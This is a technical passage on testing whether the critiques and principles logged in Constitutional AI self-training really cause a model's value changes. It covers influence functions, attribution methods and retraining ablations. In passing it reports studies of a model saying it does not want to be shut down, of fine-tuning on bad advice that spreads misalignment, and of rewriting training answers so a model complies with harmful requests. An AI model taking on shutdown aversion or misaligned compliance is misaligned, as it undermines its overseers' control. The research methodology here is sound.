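Let L(z, θ) be the loss of the model θ on training example z, and let J(θ) be the average loss over all N examples. Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise J. The gradient of J is zero there. If the developers now give one example z a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves to a point where

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

A small shift Δθ away from θ* changes ∇J by about HΔθ. H is the Hessian, a table that records how the slope of the average loss along each weight changes when any weight moves. Substituting this gives HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and so

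Δθ ≈ − ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This is the change in the weights, but the auditor cares about behaviour. She therefore picks a measure f(θ), for example the average log-probability that the model refuses a set of privacy-invading requests it never saw in training. Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of f, and dividing by ε, gives the influence function:

influence of z on f = − ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

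The gradient of f measures how much each weight affects the behaviour. The gradient of L is the direction in which the example's loss rises, and the minus sign reverses it because training lowers the loss. The inverse Hessian adjusts for the rest of the data. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. An example can move the weights far in a direction that hardly affects the loss on other examples, but not in one that would raise the loss on many of them.

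A positive influence means that extra weight on the example would strengthen the behaviour. Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding a second copy of the example, and −1/N to removing it. When Koh and Liang removed single images from the training data of a simple classifier for handwritten digits and retrained it, the results closely matched the formula's predictions. Some images of a 7 made the classifier less likely to recognise another 7. An auditor therefore can't assume that the revisions most similar to a request had the most influence on the model's answer.

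### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the matrix has 49 billion billion entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best setting of the weights. In practice, developers stop training earlier, and many settings can fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse.

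Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix and added a small constant along its diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. They then approximated that matrix with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It works in three steps:

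1. Treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring interactions between layers.
2. For each layer, compute one table of how its inputs vary together and another of how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The two small tables combined stand in for the layer's large one.
3. Find the main directions of the combined table, and measure the curvature along each of them again from data.

A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights. Its full table would have about 4 quadrillion entries, whereas EK-FAC stores about 336 million numbers.

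The auditor still has to compute a gradient for every example she wants to score. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining itself, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of it. A self-training log is far smaller, so she could score all of it.

According to Grosse and colleagues, influence functions poorly predict the effect of retraining a neural network without an example. The functions are better at predicting the effect of training the finished model further, with extra weight on the example and a penalty for moving far from the current weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training. They also left out the attention layers and studied only pretrained models, so their results may not carry over to fine-tuning.

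In one search, they looked for pretraining text that made an assistant more likely to say it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top results merely shared words with that answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top result was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer Hal seems lonely and is sorry that the crew cannot stay. If text like this also affects how a model responds to critiques and revisions, an auditor who scores only log entries won't find that text.

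### Adding up influence by principle

To find out whether the examples citing privacy drive the change in privacy behaviour, the auditor can add up their scores:

S(privacy, f) = Σ influence(z, f), over examples z whose critique cites privacy

A large group can have a large total even if its examples are ordinary, so she should compare the total with those of random groups of the same size. She should also repeat the calculation for another behaviour, such as refusing to help download a pirated film. If the privacy examples raise both kinds of refusal equally, they probably teach the model to refuse in general. She should put the ordinary helpful answers in a separate group, since they may make refusals less likely without any critique recording it.

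Grouping training examples by the principle cited in the latest critique is imprecise in Constitutional AI, because a fourth revision may keep a sentence about privacy from the first round even though the latest critique cites a different principle.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that there is also a problem with adding up the scores of individual documents, because the sum doesn't give the effect of the group. Suppose, for illustration, that n examples citing privacy produce a refusal rate of 1 − e^(−n/1000). With 5,000 examples, the rate is 99.3%. Removing one of them would lower it by about 0.0007 percentage points, so the 5,000 influences add up to only 3.4 points. Yet removing all 5,000 would lower the rate by 99.3 points.

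The auditor can reduce this problem by computing influence at several saved versions of the model. An early privacy example may have had a large effect that is no longer visible at the end of training, when thousands of other examples teach the same thing. Matlin and colleagues similarly argue that the value of data shifts during training and that looking only at the final version hides this.

Koh and Liang also derived a formula for replacing one training example with another, and it could be used to estimate what a critique contributed. Let r be the logged revision of request x, and let r₀ be the revision that the model writes when nobody gives it a critique. Then

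effect of the critique through this entry ≈ (1/N) · [ influence(x, r) − influence(x, r₀) ]

If the two revisions are the same, the estimate is zero, however influential the entry is. This estimate fits the auditor's question better than the simple sum, because it subtracts the effect the instruction to rewrite would have had alone. She would need several versions of r₀ for each entry, but she wouldn't have to retrain the model. The estimates would still be unreliable when added up over thousands of entries.

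### Splitting an example into spans

An example's loss is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient, so the example's influence can be divided among parts of its text. A critique that isn't in the training example gets no share of the influence, but a reason that the revision repeats does. The wifi revision contains both a reason, the remark about invading privacy, and a verdict, the advice against the hack.

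In an example with invented numbers, a model has only two weights and its Hessian is the identity matrix, so the inverse Hessian changes nothing. Training on the reason span pushes the weights in the direction (0.1, 0.4), and training on the verdict span pushes them in the direction (0.6, 0). These are descent directions, so they already include the minus sign. The behaviour is refusing privacy-invading requests, and its gradient is (1, 0), so only the first weight affects it.

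reason span: 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.1

verdict span: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.6

reason's share: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 14%

The reason span mostly moves the second weight, which has no effect on refusals. If that weight controls how often the model mentions privacy, the gradient for mentioning privacy is (0, 1), and all of the influence on it comes from the reason span. The same sentence could thus account for all of the change in how the model explains its refusals but little of the change in how often it refuses.

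The reason span's share also depends on the Hessian. Suppose the inverse Hessian has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so that a push on one weight also moves the other. The reason span then contributes 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 while the verdict span still contributes 0.6, so the reason span's share rises to 33%. A poor approximation of the Hessian can therefore seriously distort the split.

Even an exact share doesn't measure the effect of deleting the span. Grosse and colleagues warn that the gradient at any one token reflects information from the whole sequence. In the wifi revision, the reason precedes the verdict and makes it easier to predict, which weakens the verdict's push. Suppose that without the reason, the verdict span would push by (0.9, 0). Deleting the reason would then raise the example's total influence from 0.7 to 0.9, even though the reason's share was positive.

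Grosse and colleagues therefore also tried erasing tokens, either as targets, by dropping them from the loss, or as inputs, by replacing the numbers that represent them with zeros. For the wifi revision, erasing the reason as a target would show what the model learns from having to write it. Erasing it as an input would show how the reason changes what the model learns from the rest of the text. They didn't consider the input method fully satisfactory, but without something like it an auditor would miss that second effect.

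The order of the spans may also matter. In Grosse and colleagues' experiments, a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. If fine-tuning works the same way, a revision that refuses first and then cites privacy may teach the model to justify refusals by citing privacy, but do little to make it refuse when a request raises privacy concerns.

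Looking at spans can still reveal what whole-document scores hide. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who traced a small model's toxic language to its pretraining data. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Penalising selected tokens instead, about 2% of the total, reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten. A revision could likewise score highly because of its stock opening phrase rather than its sentence about privacy.

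### Whether the scores predict what retraining does

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested influence scores by retraining four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking, changed those examples in various ways, and retrained from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

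Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting their answers worked much better. The models declined more often when Luo and colleagues replaced the answers with ones that declined the question, and less often when the new answers attempted it. Rewriting the selected examples also had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

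They repeated the experiment with safety refusals in one model. These are its safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the model scored 0.841 without any changes to the data:

| Change to the examples | Predicted to strengthen refusals | Predicted to weaken refusals | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
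| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that were predicted to strengthen refusals lowered the score slightly, and doubling the weight of those predicted to weaken refusals raised it. Differences this small may be chance variation. Compliant answers lowered the score far more, especially in the examples with the highest predicted influence, but they also lowered it a lot in random examples. On another benchmark of harmful requests, the choice of examples hardly mattered. The score fell from 0.792 to 0.334 with the top-ranked examples and to 0.346 with random ones.

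Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting an answer doesn't test the influence function's prediction, because the new answer has a different gradient. Their success shows that the scores can be used to find places in the data where the answer matters, but not that the original answers had the predicted effect. This matters for Constitutional AI because it also keeps the request and replaces the answer. If an auditor deletes the privacy examples and sees little change, the revisions may still have mattered, since the model could have behaved very differently if those examples had contained the original, harmful answers.

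Deletion worked better in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Each result combines 12 training runs, so it is less likely to be due to chance than a result from a single run.

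The two studies are compatible. Paulo and colleagues removed eight times as large a share of the data, and their dataset consisted entirely of bad advice, whereas Luo and colleagues looked for a specific behaviour in general fine-tuning data. The effects were modest in both cases. A model trained only on the lowest-scoring examples still became misaligned.

Paulo and colleagues also looked for what the influential examples had in common. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. The influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlation was moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. The length of an example and the model's loss on it weren't very predictive either. They conclude that their method doesn't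 explain why these examples matter.

The experiment doesn't test logged reasons directly, because the bad advice came without critiques. But it shows that examples can differ greatly in their effects for reasons that an obvious description of their content doesn't capture, so the cited principle may not explain the scores.

The rankings also depend on the model. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. In a loop with several rounds, an auditor should therefore recompute the scores for each new model.

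### Attribution to a concept

An auditor usually measures behaviour by the probability of particular answers, so the wording of those answers can affect which examples come out on top. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead measure how strongly a concept is active inside the model. They choose a direction v in the activations a(x; θ) that corresponds to a concept, and use

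f(θ) = v · a(x; θ)

The rest of the influence function is unchanged. Kowal and colleagues used directions for evil and sycophancy, and an auditor could look for a direction for privacy.

In one example, a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions encouraged a user to take violent revenge and also mentioned identity verification and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by topic and computed each group's influence. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. The concept method gave high scores to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which are more closely related to the harmful behaviour.

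The paper is not entirely consistent about the method's advantage. It reports that on every dataset, removing examples by concept influence changed misalignment more than removing them by ordinary influence, but its abstract calls the two methods comparable. Both took roughly 1,200 seconds for 1,000 examples. A much simpler method, which measures how far an example's activations point along the concept direction, took 57 seconds. This simpler method sometimes failed when the training data had little to do with the behaviour, as when mistakes in maths problems made a model more evil.

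Of these methods, concept influence comes closest to identifying a reason. It could show that certain revisions make the model represent privacy more strongly when someone asks about a neighbour's wifi, but not that this representation makes the model refuse. To check that, the auditor could remove the privacy direction while the model answers, much as researchers before Kowal and colleagues did with other traits, and see whether the refusals disappear. Even if they did, she would have linked the refusals to the topic of privacy, not to the critique's claim that using the neighbour's connection without permission is wrong.

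### Disagreement between methods

Auditors can also estimate influence without the Hessian, or even gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families: those based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as measured by a separate model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and used every method to score 1,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset.

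The rankings from gradients and from text similarity were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families it stayed below about 65%, except between text similarity and shared words.

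The comparison shows that an auditor can get a different list of responsible examples by changing the method, but it doesn't show which method is right, because it doesn't include retraining. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could exploit this by picking the method that supports the claim they want to make. For example, a developer who wanted to credit a constitution could try several methods and publish the results from the one that scored privacy examples highest. Auditors should choose the method and the behaviour measure before they see the scores, and check a sample by retraining.

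Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the examples that the methods treated as similar. Several methods, including a gradient-based one, grouped safety refusals with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the model explains a limit on what it will or can answer. If attribution often groups examples by the kind of response, it may barely distinguish a refusal about privacy from one about theft, even though their critiques cite different principles.

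### When the model writes its own training data

The influence function assumes a fixed list of training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from, so an early update affects which examples exist later. Suppose an early example receives slightly more weight. The resulting difference in the model's weights then changes at every later step:

new difference = old difference + effect of the different weights on the same data + effect of having different data

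In supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, the last term is zero. In reinforcement learning it can be large. Suppose the model writes a group of four answers to the wifi request at each step, and refusals get a reward of 1 while helpful answers get 0. Under GRPO, the model learns from a group only if it contains both kinds of answer, because otherwise every advantage is zero. If the model refuses half the time, 88% of groups contain both. If an early update on some other request raises the refusal rate to 90%, only 34% do. The early example has made the model refuse more often and removed most of the model's later training on the wifi request.

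An attribution method that treats the recorded answers as fixed would miss this second effect. It could still estimate how much each recorded update pushed the model towards refusing. But the auditor couldn't use it to work out how the model would have turned out without the early example, since the model would then have written different answers and received different rewards.

The preference model is easier to study because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. An auditor could take two answers to the wifi request, one that refuses and one that asks who owns the network, and use the difference between their scores as her behaviour measure. The influence function would estimate which comparisons led the preference model to favour the refusal, and she could look up the principle used in each. This would explain only the rewards, however, and the trained model's behaviour also depends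 on which answers it happened to write and the order in which it learned from them.

### The same scores under different reasons

In Constitutional AI, shuffling the logged critiques after training, or replacing them with unrelated text, would leave the model and all the influence scores unchanged. But the total for each principle would change, because the auditor groups the scores by the principle each critique cites. A high total for privacy therefore shows that the examples whose critiques cite privacy were influential, but not that privacy made them influential.

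Matlin and colleagues similarly distinguish between finding which data contributed to a behaviour and explaining why. Reading the influential examples can suggest a pattern, but the model may depend on something else that those examples share. Getting the desired result by changing the data doesn't prove that the developers' explanation was right.

Suppose attribution identifies the 500 revisions that did most to make the model refuse the security consultant who wants to test her own router. All 500 cite privacy, and none includes a question about who owns the network. The model may have learned to protect people's privacy and misjudged her case, or it may have learned to refuse without asking questions. The influence scores are the same either way, so developers would have to retrain the model to tell which it learned. They could change the reason in those revisions while still leaving out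 the question, or add the question while keeping the reason.

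## Retraining experiments that could confirm a stated reason

Attribution can identify the revisions that mattered, but only new training runs can show whether they mattered because of the critiques. The most direct experiment would run the whole loop several times from the same starting model, changing one thing about the critiques each time. Nobody seems to have done this in full on a task about values, though there is precedent for most of the parts.

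### Five versions of one loop

Every version, or arm, starts with the same prompts, first answers, weights and ordinary helpful examples:

1. **Critiques.** The model criticises each answer under a principle and then rewrites it.
2. **Direct revisions.** The script skips the critique and goes straight to the instruction to rewrite.
3. **Shuffled critiques.** Before rewriting an answer, the model reads a critique of the answer to some other prompt.
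4. **Swapped principle.** The script cites a different principle, and the model writes new critiques and new revisions.
5. **Replaced log.** Developers keep the revisions from the first arm but overwrite the critiques in the log with unrelated text.

The developers then fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of revisions and compare the results. The training runs should differ as little as possible. For example, *Beyond Corrected Actions*, a 2026 paper on training agents to explain their mistakes, compares its full method with two ablations that change only two fixed passages in the prompt and the text the model learns to write.

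Training a model on revisions written without critiques tests whether the self-training loop needs critiques to change the model's values. Bai and colleagues compared revisions written with and without critiques, but they did not compare models trained on them.

Shuffling preserves the tone, vocabulary and average length of the critiques, so it tests whether a critique has to be about the answer in question. But after a careless shuffle, many critiques still fit their new answers, because "this is dangerous and illegal" applies to most harmful requests. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes a stricter control for one-word answers. This control reassigns the same set of words among prompts of matched difficulty and forces half of the assignments to differ from the originals. Developers could likewise swap only critiques of similar length from prompts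 about different harms.

Swapping the principle for a different one tests whether it controls the result. In Constitutional AI, the principle shapes both the instruction to criticise and the instruction to rewrite. Changing it in both instructions measures its total effect, while changing it only in the instruction to criticise measures the part of that effect that reaches the revision through the critique.

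If the model trains only on revisions, replacing the log must leave the resulting model unchanged, because the critiques never enter the gradient update. This arm therefore serves as a check on the experiment. If its model differs from the first arm's by more than hardware rounding can explain, either the critiques are affecting training, perhaps through a filter that drops entries by keyword, or the runs differ in some other way. Repeating the arm with new random seeds also shows how much the results vary when nothing relevant has changed.

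Loops that train on rewards need another control, because the model writes its own training data. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a yoked design, which starts with two identical copies of a model. Both learn from one shared sequence of answers and get the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depend on what it wrote. A similar control for logged verdicts would reward a second copy as often as the first, regardless of what the second copy wrote. A value change that appeared in both copies probably didn't come from the judge's preferences.

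### A worked example

Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful test requests before the loop, and the five arms give these invented results:

| Arm | Compliance afterwards | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | 10% | 30 |
| Direct revisions | 12% | 28 |
| Shuffled critiques | 13% | 27 |
| Swapped principle | 11% | 29 |
| Replaced log, same seeds | 10% | 30 |

Compliance falls by 30 points in the first arm and by 28 points without critiques. On these figures, at most 2 of the 30 points depend on having a critique, and those 2 might come from the extra text rather than the reasons in it. Someone who read only the first arm's log might credit the critiques with all 30 points, because a relevant critique appears next to every revision. The 3-point gap between matched and shuffled critiques is consistent with this estimate because 1 of those points is the harm done by a critique that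 doesn't fit.

Now suppose that repeated runs of the same arm vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of

2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points

so the 95% interval for the benefit of critiques runs from about −3.5 to 7.5 points. The experiment hasn't shown that the critiques helped at all. It does suggest that most of the change doesn't need them, because even 7.5 points would be only a quarter of the fall.

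The number of runs per arm needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, when runs vary by σ, is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

With σ and δ both equal to 2 points, this gives 16 runs per arm. For a difference of 6 points, two would do.

### False changes in audits of self-training

Testing also introduces error, beyond the spread between runs. In *Phantom Gains* (August 2026), Xu, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own maths solutions for three rounds and gave the same tests to a frozen copy, whose weights never changed. When they took one answer per problem at the least random setting, the frozen copy appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 of 200 problems and gain the ability to solve 6 others, a change on 7.5% of the problems.

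Most of these flips occurred because servers process many requests together. Sending the requests one at a time reduced the flips from 8% to 2%. An audit that takes one answer per request could therefore report new refusals even if nobody had retrained the model.

Xu and colleagues found seven such failures, each of which reversed a conclusion in their own study:

| Measurement failure | False conclusion | Remedy |
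|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | A frozen model loses 1.5 problems for each one it gains | Take many answers and estimate a success rate |
| One success counted as a new ability | A frozen model gains 28% of the problems it had never solved | Apply the same measure to a frozen model |
| Fixed limit on answer length | The most effective training does the most damage | Record how many answers hit the limit |
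| Too few problems | Two training methods don't differ | Calculate the necessary number beforehand |
| One training run | One method destroys fewer abilities than another | Train at least three times |
| Too few refusal prompts | Self-training lowers refusals by 10 points | Use a larger set of prompts |
| Frozen model compared only once | The stricter measure of new abilities gives no false positives | Reuse every test of the untrained model |

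The refusal result is the closest to an audit of values. The apparent 10-point drop came from a test with 10 prompts and disappeared with 50. Three repetitions of the probe gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so Xu and colleagues claim only that any real change is smaller than about 11 points. The probe is too imprecise to answer the 2-point question in the worked example.

The length limit could also distort an audit of values. One model learned a wordier style from a stronger teacher, and the share of its answers that reached the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The grader marked unfinished answers wrong. If critiques made revisions longer, a judge that saw only the first part of an answer might miss a refusal at the end.

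Training runs with the same method and data could also give opposite results. Self-training on majority-vote answers lost 0.55 problems for every problem gained in one run, but 1.53 and 1.33 in two others. In a separate reinforcement-learning run, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96% because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly. Anyone monitoring only the training labels would have thought this run was improving, because the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 77.9% to 85.1%.

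These figures come from one family of models and from maths, so they don't predict the size of the errors in an audit of values. The remedies still apply, and some take very little extra work. Since every training run starts with a test of the same untrained model, five arms with three runs each provide 15 such tests. Xu and colleagues found that, for one of their measures, four tests were too few to estimate the false-positive rate and the estimate stabilised at about nine.

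### Does the change reach the cases the reason covers?

An overall rate can hide a large effect on particular kinds of request. Suppose that half of the test requests in the worked example concern privacy and half concern fraud, that none appeared in training, and that the model complied with 40% of each at first. The main arm cites a principle about privacy, and the swapped arm cites one about fraud. The averages above are compatible with these rates:

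| Arm | Privacy | Fraud | Fall on privacy minus fall on fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| Direct revisions | 7% | 17% | 10 |
| Shuffled critiques | 9% | 17% | 8 |
| Swapped principle | 16% | 6% | −10 |

If a change was made to protect privacy, it should affect unseen privacy cases more than unrelated ones, and here it does. Changing the principle shifts the gap between the two kinds of cases by 20 points, although overall compliance differs by only 1 point. Even if each of the four rates in this comparison varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the combination has a standard deviation of 4, so a 20-point shift is unlikely to be chance.

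However, direct revisions show the same preference for privacy cases. The principle therefore determines where the change occurs, but it can do so through the instruction to rewrite. The test supports the claim that the privacy principle changed the model, but not that the critiques citing it did.

The result depends heavily on the choice of cases. *MedConstBench* (2026) compared ten models under four constitutions on questions of medical ethics. Scores for beneficence, the duty to do good, were already high and barely changed, while scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most. If a model already refused almost every request about fraud, a general increase in refusals would appear mostly in requests about privacy and look like a special concern for privacy. The fraud and privacy requests should therefore have similar refusal rates before retraining.

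The test prompts should also separate the reason from the words that usually accompany it. The privacy cases should include one about reading a housemate's diary, even if no training prompt mentioned diaries. The test should also include the security consultant's question about her own router, which a concern for privacy gives no reason to refuse.

*Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to make their stated principles match their behaviour, provides a template for choosing test cases progressively further from the training data. It tests new requests under familiar principles, then whole categories left out of training, then principles left out of training. Agreement between principles and behaviour improved on all three, which was the goal of the training. In a test of a stated reason, however, an equally large improvement under unrelated principles would count against the reason.

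Each kind of behaviour also needs its own control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs almost every harmful fine-tuning dataset with a control dataset that has the same prompts and format but different answers. On a measure of dangerous content, training on the harmful datasets shifted models by 0.175, while training on the controls shifted them by −0.016. The average shift in overall misalignment across 104 control models was −0.023, but one shifted by 0.275, which an average over other models' controls would not have shown.

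### Experiments that come close

Kim and colleagues compared how no critique, a generic critique, a mismatched critique and a matched critique affected revisions, but didn't repeat that comparison on trained models. Their training experiments instead varied which critic wrote the matched critiques. Critiques from a critic rewarded for critique quality improved revisions by 1.90 points, compared with 1.49 for gpt-oss-120B's critiques, but the model trained with that critic's help scored slightly lower, at 75.18 against 75.41. This reversal may be chance, because the margins of error reflect variation between repeated answers from one trained model, not between repeated training runs. Still, results on revisions can't replace results on trained models.

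*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) did retrain a model with parts of its feedback removed. A small student model rewrote its wrong maths solutions after a stronger teacher had supplied a critique and the correct answer. Relative to the full method, average accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Feedback to the student | Loss, in points |
|---|---|
| Critique without the correct answer | 0.85 |
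| Generic feedback in place of both | 1.46 |
| Correct answer without the critique | 5.90 |

Removing the critique alone lowered performance four times as much as replacing all the feedback with generic feedback, probably because the student learned to state the answer it had been given without working it out. Deleting a critique can therefore change the effect of the rest of the prompt, so a necessity test alone may overstate the critique's contribution. The full method beat ordinary distillation by 4.57 points, and generic feedback seems to preserve roughly two thirds of that gain. Each variant had one training run, and results varied by about half a point between seeds. The critique was also in the teacher's context during training, so it could affect the weights in a way that it can't in Constitutional AI.

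In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) tested whether small coding models learn from the content of their errors. He trained one add-on on real pairs of tasks and errors, and another on the same material with the errors assigned to the wrong tasks. The untrained model and the model with real pairs each passed the public tests on 8 tasks, while the model with mismatched pairs passed on 10. İşcan warns that numbers this small don't show that the versions are equivalent. His decision rule is more useful here than his result. Under that rule, a method must beat the untreated baseline and then a placebo of the same form before anyone credits its content.

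In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) ran a version of the swapped-principle arm for constitutions. They trained small add-ons for Qwen3.5-4B on about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution. From the same initial settings, they trained others on documents based on a values-free handbook about careful work. The two sets of documents came from nearly identical procedures, and they repeated the training with three seeds.

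The handbook itself made the model less likely to refuse and easier to trick into harmful answers, so a comparison with the untrained model understates the constitution's effect. Against attacks spread over several messages, the constitution add-on improved the model's defences by about 15 points. Subtracting the handbook add-on from it raised the improvement to about 30 points.

The worked example has the same weakness, because it measures every fall in compliance from the untrained model's 40%. An extra arm, in which the model rewrites answers under a principle about spelling, could show how much the retraining process itself changes compliance. If compliance rose to 45% in that arm, the values in the main arm would have lowered it by 35 points, not 30. Lowet and Kurzeja varied the document behind the training data, not a critique, so their experiment can't show what a logged reason adds.

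### Evidence from inside the model

Internal measurements can support a result from these arms, provided that the researchers take them in every arm. Suppose they find a direction in the activations that corresponds to privacy. It would support the logged reason if three things held:

- The direction responds more strongly to unseen privacy cases in the model trained with critiques than in the models trained with direct revisions or a swapped principle.
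- Removing it restores compliance with privacy-invading requests.
- Removing it leaves refusals about fraud mostly intact.

If the direction were just as strong after direct revisions, it would show what the revisions had taught and nothing about the critiques.

In Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment, the directions that the add-ons learned from the constitution partly overlapped with those learned from the handbook, probably because both sets of documents shared a style and format. Without the handbook for comparison, that overlap would have looked like an effect of the constitution.

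Researchers can also examine the training signal before training a model. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* does this for self-distillation, where the critique is in the teacher's context. It compares a critique of the student's answer with a critique from another problem, and measures how each changes the probability of the student's words just after an error. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.2's critiques lowered the signal at those words by 0.62 standard deviations relative to error-free passages, while Qwen3-1.7B's critiques of its own answers lowered it by only 0.07. A weak model's self-critiques may therefore produce almost no correction just after an error.

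When a model is trained on revisions, researchers could compare the gradients from two revisions for each prompt, one written after a critique and one written without it. If the gradients were nearly the same across the log, the critiques would be unlikely to produce a different model. Researchers would still need to retrain if the gradients differed, because large differences in individual gradients can cancel out.

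### One entry, one principle or one batch

Retraining probably cannot confirm a single entry. Suppose all 731,000 critiques in Constitutional AI together account for 2 points of a value change. If they contribute equally, each accounts for less than 0.000003 points. By the formula above, detecting one critique's effect against a run-to-run spread of 2 points would take more than eight trillion runs per arm.

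Fixing the random seeds doesn't solve this. Changing one critique might produce a measurably different model, but so might changing a comma, because small differences can grow during training. Only an average over many seeds would separate the effect of the critique's reason from such accidents. An unusual entry might be an exception. For example, if only one revision in the dataset dealt with reading diaries, its effect on questions about diaries might be large enough to detect.

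Groups of entries are much easier to test. An experimenter could switch off one principle's critiques by having the script prompt for a direct revision whenever it draws that principle. If those critiques had lowered compliance with privacy-invading requests by 8 points, a handful of runs would be enough to detect the effect. Khursheed and colleagues have already run an experiment that left out a principle, the rule against harm, and they also repeated some of their later training runs.

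Leaving out one principle at a time can underestimate the critiques' influence when critiques about different principles have overlapping effects. Suppose compliance is 10% with every critique, 10.5% without those about privacy, 10.5% without those about legality, and 16% without both sets. Removing both sets together raises compliance by 6 percentage points, while the increases from removing each set separately add up to only 1 point.

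A better design switches the critiques for several principles on and off at once. With 16 principles and 32 runs, a balanced plan can have each principle's critiques on in 16 runs and off in the other 16, so every run contributes to the estimate for every principle. Testing the principles one at a time with the same precision would take 272 runs, 16 for each principle and 16 for the full loop. Kowal and colleagues describe a related method called datamodeling, which retrains on many subsets of the data and fits a simple model to predict the outcome for a new subset. Estimating the interaction between each of the 120 pairs of principles would still take more runs, so developers would have to choose pairs they suspect of interacting, such as privacy and legality.

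The same approach works for any batch that developers define in advance, such as all the entries from one round or the 500 revisions that most influenced the model to refuse the security consultant. A positive result would confirm that the critiques in the batch jointly caused part of the refusals, but not that any particular critique did. The consultant could still use the result to argue for correcting the whole batch.

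Cost depends mainly on how much text the model has to regenerate. Direct revisions, shuffled critiques and swapped principles each require a new set of revisions, while the replaced log requires none. Developers can save money by reusing one set of revisions for all of an arm's training runs, but the measured spread then leaves out chance variation in the revisions. They can also stop early if critiqued and direct revisions are statistically indistinguishable, because models trained on them will differ only by chance. Small models and add-ons make repeated training affordable. Xu and colleagues spent $282 on the extra seeds, the most expensive of their seven remedies. But critiques may matter less for large models, as in Bai and colleagues' ablation, so a small-model result needs to be checked with at least a few runs at full size.

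### What each pattern of results would support

Each verdict assumes enough runs to separate real differences from chance:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Critiques, direct revisions and shuffled critiques all produce the same change | The loop doesn't need critiques to produce the change |
| Critiques beat direct revisions, but shuffled critiques do equally well | Having a critique helps, but its reason is not confirmed |
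| Critiques beat direct revisions and shuffled ones, but swapping the principle changes neither the size of the change nor the cases it reaches | Specific criticism helps, but the cited principle is not confirmed |
| Swapping the principle changes which cases improve, with or without critiques | The principle is a cause, mostly by a route that bypasses the critique |
| Critiques beat direct and shuffled ones, mainly on unseen cases that the principle covers, and the advantage moves when the principle changes only in the instruction to criticise | The critiques and the principle they cite are causes of part of the change |
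| Replacing the log changes the model | The critiques have another route into training, or the experiment has a fault |
| The differences are no larger than the spread between runs | No verdict on the critiques |

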